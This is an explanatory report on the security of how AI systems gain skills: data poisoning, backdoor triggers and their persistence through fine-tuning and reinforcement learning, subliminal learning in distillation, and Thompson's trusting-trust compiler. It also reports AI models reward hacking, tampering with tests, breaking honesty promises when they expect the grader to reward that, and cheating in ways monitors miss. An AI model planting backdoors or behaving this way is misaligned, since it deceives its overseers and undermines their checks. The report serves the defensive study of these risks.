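# Relearning or importing capabilities: the security of the ways AI systems gain new skills

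## The routes by which an AI system gains a skill

An AI system can gain a new skill, such as translating contracts or repairing spreadsheets, in several ways. Its developers can train it on examples of the task, or train it to imitate another model that already does the task well. They can also take over a model that someone else has trained, or hand the system a tool or a set of written instructions. Training on examples and imitation are forms of *relearning*: the system gains the skill through its own training or writing. Taking over a model, a tool or a set of instructions is *importing*, because someone else has finished the component. (Studies of machine unlearning, which try to remove skills from models, use "relearning" for the return of a removed skill. "Recovery" is a clearer name for that.)

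Importing is common because relearning can be expensive. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But an imported component that does its job well may also have *hidden behaviour*, which is anything a system does, or would do in some situation, that the people who adopted it have not seen. Relearning seems safer because the developer starts from material that people can read. How much safer it is depends on what enters the system by each route and what a person can examine beforehand.

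### Models, weights and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by choosing one token after another. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the learned numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Even a small language model has hundreds of millions of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output on the training examples.

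Developers usually train AI models in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the result is a *base model*. The term also covers any trained model used as the starting point for another. *Fine-tuning* trains a base model further on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. It changes the model's existing weights, so it starts from whatever capabilities the base model already has, wanted or unwanted.

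A model on its own only produces output. An AI system combines a model with other parts, such as a chat window, content filters or web access. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. This makes hidden behaviour more serious, because an agent can mistakenly delete a file as well as write something wrong.

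### A backdoor in miniature

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the example of a small model that answers questions about capital cities. Users often add a guess of their own, and the model should give the right answer regardless. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. But if the user puts a certain short phrase, unrelated to geography, before the same question, the model agrees that the answer is Quito.

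The phrase is the *trigger*, and a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains it is a *backdoor*. Researchers describe such a model with two fractions, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives their usual definitions. The *attack success rate* is the fraction of inputs with the trigger on which the hidden behaviour appears. If the model agrees with the wrong guess on 196 of 200 questions that contain the phrase, the rate is 0.98. *Clean accuracy* is the fraction of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly.

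An attack success rate needs a baseline, because some models occasionally agree with a user's wrong guess even without the trigger phrase. A rate of 0.10 would mean little for a model that already accepts a tenth of wrong guesses. In Khilar's example, a working backdoor has a rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88.

### From raw data to finished tools

The routes differ in how finished the thing is when the system takes it in.

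Raw data is the least finished form in which an AI system can receive a skill. The model acquires the skill by training on a collection of texts, images or recordings. A person can examine any single item, but a pre-training collection is too large for anyone to examine in full.

Another route is *distillation*, in which one model, the student, trains to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In text distillation the student receives only text the teacher wrote, which a person can read. In probability distillation it also receives the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, which are long tables of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. One person could read that many, but reading them may not reveal everything the student will learn, since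 in *subliminal learning* a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that have no visible connection with the trait.

An adopter who imports a model's whole weights takes in everything that the supplier's training left in them. The weights are matrices of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the model will do. Models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, hosts more than two million models. Some model files can also run program code as they load, so the adopter may import more than weights. An adopter can use the weights as they are, fine-tune them, or *merge* them, which means combining the weights of several models into one model without further training.

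An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights, usually of the low-rank kind called LoRA, that loads on top of a base model and changes its behaviour. It has fewer weights than a whole model, but they are no easier to read. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that an adapter can alter behaviour without changing any of the base model's weights. Checking that the base model's file is unchanged therefore gives no assurance about the base model and adapter together.

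The most finished things a system can import are tools and *written skills*. A tool is a program that an agent can call. A written skill is a package of instructions that an agent reads to learn how to do a task. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) lists the usual contents: a main file of instructions, scripts for installation and other work, a list of required software, and configuration files. People install such packages much as they install browser extensions, often from public registries. Tools and written skills add prose and program code to the system without changing the model's weights. A person can read both the prose and the code, unless the tool runs on someone else's server or the package fetches more software when it installs.

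A more finished component is not always harder to read. Weights and adapters are the hardest to read, but a written skill may be a few pages of plain English. Written skills are difficult for a different reason. The agent treats the instructions as trusted text, and its behavior depends on the underlying model as well as the wording.

In practice, developers mix the routes. A company that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own documents combines importing with relearning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, adds third-party data, models and plug-ins to the dependencies that AI inherits from ordinary software. *Provenance*, the record of where a model, data set or tool came from and how it was made, has to cover every layer, because a record of the company's documents alone would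 leave out most of what is in the weights.

### Three sources of hidden behaviour

Hidden behaviour may come from a hostile supplier who deliberately conceals it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) considers a supplier who distributes a model that behaves normally on clean inputs and passes the standard evaluations, but produces harmful output when a trigger appears. The supplier need not have made the whole component, since controlling a small part of the training data may be enough.

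An honest supplier can pass on a trait that it does not know about and so cannot disclose. A teacher model may have a bias that its developers never noticed, or a programmer may publish a tool with a security hole. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) deals only with unintended flaws of this kind. Signatures and a good reputation do little against such mistakes, although they help against impostors.

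The adopter's own training can also create a trait that none of the components had. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data are benign, a finding that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites from earlier work. Checking what the adopter imported would not reveal such a trait, because it did not exist until the adopter began training.

Deliberate and accidental flaws call for different evidence. A hostile supplier can study the checks and design flaws that evade them, so a check that catches most accidental flaws may catch few deliberate ones. A high success rate for deliberate backdoors shows what an attacker can achieve, but it does not show how often ordinary components carry hidden behaviour. Relearning a skill protects against a supplier's flaws only by removing the supplier, so it does not protect against flaws that the new training creates.

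### Why a test of skill misses a trigger

The usual way to judge a component is to test whether it does the task. The score on such a test is an average over the inputs that the tester chose. Let *p* be the share of test questions that happen to contain the trigger, *a* the model's accuracy without the trigger, and *b* its accuracy with it. The expected score is then

(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*,

which differs from *a* by only *p*(*a* − *b*). If no question contains the trigger, *p* is zero and the backdoor has no effect on the score at all.

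A trigger that appears only occasionally is still hard to notice. If a model with a clean accuracy of 0.88 gets every question with the trigger wrong, and one question in 10,000 contains the trigger, its expected score falls by less than 0.0001. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the score by about 0.01, and nine times in ten the test would not contain the trigger at all. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues includes rarity in normal operation in its definition, because a common trigger would make the model perform visibly worse and its users would grow suspicious.

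Testing more questions of the same kind does not solve the problem, and guessing the trigger is unlikely to work either. The main model in Khilar's study has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which gives about 5.8 × 10^18 sequences of four tokens. At a million sequences a second, a tester would need about 185,000 years to try them all. The search could be much shorter, since phrases close to the trigger plausibly set off the behaviour too, but a tester who does not know that there is a backdoor has no starting point for the search.

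A skill test can also miss hidden behaviour that has no trigger, simply because the test measures something else. For example, a translation benchmark doesn't test whether the model flatters its users.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers faced the same question long before language models existed. Its classic statement is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. The lecture is about compilers, which translate the source code that people write and read into an executable that the computer runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used an older version to compile each new one.

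Thompson first showed that a compiler can inherit something harmless in this way. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source once and compile it. They can then replace the number with the symbol itself, because the compiler they are now using already translates the symbol into 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each later compiler inherits it from the one that compiled it.

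A flaw can be passed on in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and copied both changes into any compiler it compiled. He then restored the compiler's clean source, but compiling that source with the altered compiler produced another altered compiler. The login program therefore stayed compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

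Karger and Schell had already published the idea in 1974, in a study of the Multics operating system, as Wheeler (2009) recounts in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Thompson also implemented it, and Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, obtained his original program, 99 lines and a short script, and ran it. Another group at Bell Labs had taken a copy of the altered compiler. They noticed that it grew each time it compiled itself and eventually stopped it from passing on the alteration, though by Thompson's account they never found out what the alteration was. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, showed that an ordinary build tool can pass on an alteration in the same way across a whole Linux distribution.

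Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Read strictly, this requires more than rebuilding software from source. A user who accepts only source code and compiles all of it still depends on their compiler, and Wheeler remarks that this policy "simply moves the attack location". Rebuilding from clean source therefore helps only as far as the build tools are sound.

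Wheeler's remedy uses a second, independently developed compiler. In the simplest case, one compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect's executable corresponds to its source, the final output should match that executable bit for bit. A match means that the executable contains nothing absent from its source, unless both compilers carry the same flaw. Someone still has to read the source, because a match does not show that it is harmless.

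Relearning a skill is like rebuilding a program from source. The training data correspond to the source code, and everything else that shapes the result corresponds to the compiler. This can include the training software, the base model being fine-tuned, the teacher model in distillation, or the agent that writes a skill for its own use. When one of these is already a trained model, the new system may inherit problems from it even if the training data are clean.

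The analogy with software fails in two ways, and both make AI harder to check. First, source code specifies what a program will do, so a careful reader can in principle find the flaw, whereas training data only influence what a model will do. Second, Wheeler's comparison requires the same source to produce the same executable every time, but training runs that start from different random numbers produce different weights, as Khilar notes of repeated runs of a single design. A developer who trains a second model to check the first therefore has to compare the models' behavior rather than their files, and will miss a difference that appears only under a trigger unless the tests happen to include that trigger.

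## Training on data, from scratch or on top of another model

A developer who trains a model from random weights inherits nothing from an earlier model. This is the closest machine learning comes to rebuilding a program with a clean compiler. However, an outsider may still have tampered with the training data, and the training process can produce behaviour that nobody planned. Most developers instead continue training a model that someone else has released, and they keep any hidden behaviour that their own training fails to remove.

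### Planted documents

Data poisoning means planting material in a training set so that models trained on it acquire a hidden behaviour. It is a particular worry for language models because their pre-training data come largely from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

The size of these collections once seemed to offer some protection, because researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1% in a 2024 experiment. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the required percentage were fixed, poisoning would get harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text.

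In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing, and trained more models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the data and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

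The hidden behaviour was to write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Researchers can measure this in a base model without further training, though few attackers would want it. They used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, which is low for ordinary prose and high for random characters. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size.

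The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this more than twentyfold difference had almost no effect on the result. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Consistent with this, models of different sizes acquired the backdoor at similar stages of training, when they had seen about the same number of planted documents.

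Someone reading a sample of the training data would probably miss the planted documents. If every document in the largest training set were 1,680 tokens long, the set would contain about 155 million documents, and one in 619,000 would be planted. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding even one of the planted ones. A program can search the whole set, but whoever writes it needs some idea of what to look for. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which models learned responses to prompts that never appeared in the training data, so filtering alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

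An attacker also doesn't need much access. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-weight model. Making a training set larger is therefore a poor defence. Limiting who can add to it helps more, and is easier for a company's own records than for the web.

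A planted behaviour may fade if the model continues training on clean data. Souly and colleagues tested this in separate runs on a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, planting a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The attack success rate was close to 1.00 when the poisoning stopped, and it declined slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps. How fast it declined depended on how the planted documents had been mixed with the clean ones. In one comparison, the backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had tested only three mixtures, the researchers did not propose a general rule.

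They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The earlier evidence they cite is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived those stages, but in models of at most 7 billion weights that had not trained on the usual amount of data for their size. Behaviours more complicated than writing gibberish or changing language may also need more than 250 documents. And 13 billion weights is small compared with today's leading models.

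Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, but there too the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, even those containing a similar-looking phrase. They also did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data.

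### Emergent misalignment

A developer who read every training example might still fail to predict what the model would learn from them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. The model began to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful advice and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming. On a small set of selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning that they went against what the developers of such a model intend.

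The effect depended on what the user had asked for. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user requested insecure code for a computer security class, but left the code the same, the effect disappeared. A common explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to act as a certain kind of character. An assistant that slips security holes into a stranger's program is malicious and would also give bad medical advice, while one that writes the same code to help a teacher is not malicious.

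Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Its wider misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger. So a backdoor can affect far more than the behaviour in the planted examples, and a tester who knew about the insecure code would still have underestimated the problem.

*Reinforcement learning* can have similar effects. In this method, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The model may learn to score well without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code, which is called *reward hacking*. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that reward hacking can generalise to deception and to sabotage of research. This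 can happen if the model finds a loophole in the scoring, even when nobody has planted anything.

How far the misbehaviour spreads varies widely. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines models that had first gone through character training, which gives a model a chosen set of values and preferences. Egregious emergent misalignment stayed at or below 0.5% after every kind of further training in the study, including training that rewarded hacking. This result is not directly comparable with the fifth that Betley and colleagues found, because the models, training and questions all differed, but it shows that narrow bad training need not produce a broadly malicious model.

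The same experiments often produced smaller changes. The character training had given the models preferences for cheese and for America. After further reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, with no reward against either preference, the preference for cheese remained at 90.0% to 99.7%. The preference for America ranged from 18.8% to 89.0%, depending on the model and the reward.

### How a reward changes traits that it does not measure

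*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses simple mathematics to show how this can happen. It treats a model's possible answers as a population in which training makes some members more common and others rarer. Let *s* be 1 for an answer that shows a trait, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 otherwise. Let *T* be the average of *s*, which is the share of answers that show the trait. Let *ω* be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of an answer.

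After the step, the share of answers with the trait is the average of *ωs*, weighting each answer by its old probability. The average of *ω* is 1, because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. The change in the trait is therefore

Δ*T* = E[*ωs*] − E[*s*] = E[*ωs*] − E[*ω*]E[*s*] = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where E stands for an average and Cov for the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Biologists know this as the selection part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. (The full equation has a second term, which matters when the trait is a pattern inside the network and the pattern itself can shift during training.)

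For example, suppose that 40% of a model's answers agree with the user, and that a training step makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely. They now make up 48%. The covariance is 0.08, which equals the rise of eight percentage points. The reward does not appear in the formula, so if agreeable answers happen to score better, they become more common even though the reward was for something else.

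Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with half a billion weights, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic does better by following hints that are right half the time. When at least half of the hints in training were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The equation's estimates closely tracked this change throughout training.

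Such a model could look successful, because its score would rise in training and improve just as much on a test with equally reliable hints. The problem would appear only when someone deliberately gave it bad hints. The setting is artificial and the model is tiny, but the covariance formula does not depend on model size.

Several groups are trying to turn this kind of reasoning into a method for finding where bad traits come from. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A developer who knew which pressure had produced a trait could change that part of the training, instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards.

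### Models that aim at the reward

Training could favour an interest in the reward itself. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from reward hacking, which is unintended action that earns a high reward. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly, whether or not its developers wanted that action. In one of Meinke's examples, a model sees that it could cheat on some software tests, reasons that the grader would probably catch it, and does the work honestly. The model behaves as intended, but it might cheat if it thought the grader would not notice.

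Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike, and ordinary tests can't tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that valued honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. Then they gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

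They could have put the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but a capable model might have recognised that as a test and done what it thought the testers wanted. The documents also had to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's, because in preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, the models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied this method to *checkpoints*, copies saved partway through training, of a version of OpenAI's o3 that had gone through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. An earlier checkpoint broke its promise in 40% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. At a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference had grown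 from 16 percentage points to 78.

A test with less at stake gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues used documents to teach models that the grader and some other party preferred opposite coding conventions, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the course of o3's training, the model followed the grader's preference more often, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. There was little or no such trend when the documents gave opposite preferences to two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership. The researchers had also checked the method on three models, each deliberately trained to please either the grader, the users or the leadership, and it identified the right party each time.

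Training on reward hacking strengthened the tendency. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, that had been trained this way, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues had not trained the hacking version themselves, so it was a fair test of whether the method could recognise a reward-hacking model.

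These results do not show that the o3 model OpenAI released behaves this way, because the checkpoints had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which were mostly about code. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, failed to reproduce the finding on Olmo 3, an open model. It used published checkpoints from before and after the model's reinforcement learning. This is only one small replication attempt, but it suggests that the amount or kind of training matters.

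Diverse training tasks may encourage reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a habit suited to one kind of task doesn't help on others. *Physics of RL* explores this conjecture with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided the tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at first, the more diverse the tasks must be, and this threshold is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. If real training works like this, developers who broaden training to make models more capable will also make reward-seeking more likely.

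During training, developers can add a monitor that checks the model's attempts and lowers the reward for any that look like cheating. But Hu and colleagues note that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor does not detect, so the monitor becomes less effective as training goes on and the remaining cheating is the hardest to see. They instead let the model learn from the detected cheating, but confine what it learns to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented cheating that the monitor had missed. They have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

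### Starting from someone else's model

Developers often do only the last part of a model's training. For example, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) reports that Cursor's programming model, Composer 2, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by another developer. Cursor then continued the pre-training, fine-tuned the model briefly and put it through a large amount of reinforcement learning. A developer might hope that this much new training would overwrite any backdoor in the original weights.

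Zhan and colleagues measured how much of a backdoor survives such a process. They started with two programming models, with 7 billion and 30 billion weights, that issued a harmful command when a trigger was present. They then trained both as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning on examples of successful software repair and then by reinforcement learning on similar tasks.

| Attack success rate | 7-billion-weight model | 30-billion-weight model |
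|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 100% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning | 20% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed essentially none of what was left. (Each figure comes from 100 inputs, so 7% and 8% differ by a single case.) Continuing to fine-tune the smaller model on the same data weakened the backdoor further but didn't eliminate it. On 100 inputs without the trigger, the models never issued the harmful command during the reinforcement learning stage. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but a developer who ran the same test would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

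The explanation is probably that clean data don't contain the trigger. Fine-tuning moves a model's answers towards those in the examples, and if no example contains the trigger, none corrects the model's response to it. A rare trigger can easily be missing from a fine-tuning set, just as it can from a skill test, and the set that Zhan and colleagues used had only 5,000 examples.

Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because it can only reward or penalise what the model does. On tasks without the trigger, the model does not issue the harmful command, so there is nothing to penalise. In the covariance formula, *s* is zero for every attempt, so its covariance with any reward is also zero. Soubki and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation, where a trait that none of the possible answers displayed could neither spread nor die out.

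Fine-tuning still reduced the attack success rate because a network uses the same weights for many purposes, and changing them for one task also disturbs what they do elsewhere. This disturbance is accidental and may not remove the backdoor completely. By contrast, clean data do exercise traits that appear in ordinary use, such as the preference for America that faded under harmless training. Further training is therefore more likely to change a supplier's everyday biases than a backdoor triggered by a rare input.

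In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models that inserted security holes into code when a trigger was present. The behaviour persisted through reinforcement learning meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless, and backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Zhan and colleagues describe a more recent experiment by Boisvert and colleagues. Reinforcement learning made the agents better at their tasks but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged, so improvement on the task does not show that a backdoor is disappearing.

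Desirable traits can also withstand later training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), from OpenAI, describes a model that researchers rewarded for a range of beneficial traits and then fine-tuned on harmful data. Its alignment score fell less than the score of a model without the reinforcement learning, by an average of 0.26 points over three broad tests of alignment and 0.07 over two tests about health. The comparison model had received less training overall, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the choice of traits. If so, a supplier's reinforcement learning might also entrench traits that an adopter would rather remove.

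An attack success rate of 7% or 20%, even if down from 100%, can still be too high for an agent that handles many inputs. If each encounter with the trigger were independent, a model with a 7% rate would have a 52% chance of issuing the harmful command at least once in ten encounters, and a model with a 20% rate would have an 89% chance. These rates also come from particular backdoors under particular training, and a supplier may have made a more durable backdoor. A developer who learned what the trigger was could train against it directly, but clean training is attractive because it does not require that knowledge. The other way to avoid inheriting a backdoor through the weights is to train a new network to imitate the model's outputs.

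## Distillation and traits that the training data do not show

Developers who use text distillation commonly delete whatever looks harmful from the teacher's text before the student trains on it. But *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that the student can still pick up a trait from the teacher after this kind of filtering.

### Learning to love owls from numbers

The researchers begin with an ordinary assistant model. They turn it into the teacher by adding a *system prompt*, an instruction at the start of every conversation, which says that the model loves owls. They then show the teacher a few numbers and ask it to continue the list, and it writes, for example, 285, 574, 384. A program discards every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format. The researchers then fine-tune a new copy of the original model, without the system prompt, on the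 remaining lists. When they ask this student for its favourite animal, it names the owl more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

To check whether training on any model's numbers would have this effect, Cloud and colleagues trained a control student on lists that the original model had written without the system prompt. The owl-loving teacher's student showed a stronger preference for owls than either the control student or the original model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a cat-loving teacher and 100,000 training examples. When asked which animal they loved, the original model named a cat in 8% of its answers and the students in 42%.

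Cloud and colleagues also found the effect for favourite trees, and with teachers that wrote program code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Training on insecure code had made one teacher misaligned. The researchers kept only its correct and harmless-looking solutions, but the student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through lists of numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

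Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data by reading many examples themselves and asking language models to classify them, but neither approach worked reliably. However, shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, so the signal can't consist only of how often each number occurs. Shuffling would be no use for code or mathematics, where the order of the text matters.

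What the student acquires may differ from what the teacher had. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats, and these students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as the students of the cat-lover. They had picked up the subject without the attitude. (This was not true of every trait. Students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson rarely called it their favourite.)

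Related traits can also strengthen together. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colours, cities or animals and measured how much the student's probability of answering with each of the 30 increased. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". A developer who knew the teacher's exact bias and tested the student only for that could therefore underestimate the change.

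### When the trait passes and when it does not

The same lists of numbers can have a large effect on one student and almost none on another. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the student picked up the trait when it was trained through a LoRA adapter, but not when all of its weights could change. Adapters of medium *rank* (the number of independent directions in which an adapter can change each table of weights) transferred the trait best. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of training with LoRA.

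Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that this conclusion was too reassuring. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for adapters of every rank. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank, the smallest adapters transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. With 500,000 lists, however, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats.

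Feng and colleagues suggest that the student fits its data in the simplest way it can. A student that can change every weight has enough capacity to memorise a small set of lists one by one. A rank-1 adapter has much less capacity, so a general shift towards cats may be an easier way for it to fit them all. Memorising also becomes harder as the number of different lists grows, which would explain why more data had the same effect as a smaller adapter. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times worked poorly compared with adding new ones.

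This makes it hard to certify a data set as safe. A developer might train a small test student on part of the data and find no sign of the trait, then pass the trait on by training the real student on all of the data. Developers also commonly choose small adapters and large data sets for reasons of cost and quality.

Whether a student shows a trait can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers. It did so in 13.0% with no system prompt and in 0.9% with the model's usual prompt, which identifies it as Qwen. The ChatGPT prompt acted much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted a backdoor. Someone who tested the student only with its usual prompt would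 have concluded that it had not picked up the teacher's preference.

### Why unrelated data can move a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. The theorem is easiest to follow when the student trains to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the case that Zhang and Chen (2026) sketch in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

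Let *θ* be the weights of the model from which teacher and student both start. The teacher's weights are *θ* + *D*, where *D* is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let *f* be the outputs that the student has to imitate, on whatever inputs the developer has chosen. For a small change in the weights, the outputs change roughly in proportion:

*f*(*θ* + *D*) ≈ *f*(*θ*) + *JD*.

Here *J* is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. *JD* is therefore the difference that the teacher's change makes to the outputs.

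The student starts at *θ*, so at first its outputs differ from the teacher's by *JD*. The gradient of half the squared difference is −*J*ᵀ*JD*. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, by a step whose size depends on the learning rate *η*, and the student's first update is

*U* = *η* *J*ᵀ*JD*.

To compare this update with the teacher's change, take their inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction:

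*D*ᵀ*U* = *η* *D*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*JD* = *η*‖*JD*‖².

The right-hand side is a squared length multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect the outputs that the student imitates. The argument doesn't depend on the subject of the training data, so it applies to lists of numbers as much as to questions about owls.

This guarantees little about any particular trait, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose the teacher's change is *D* = (2, −1) and the student imitates a single output, the sum of the two weights. Then *J* = (1, 1), *JD* = 1, and the student's first update is *η*(1, 1). Its inner product with *D* is *η*, which is positive, as the theorem requires. But the student's second weight goes up, although the teacher's went down. A trait that depended on the first weight would pass to the student, but one that depended on the second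 would move in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

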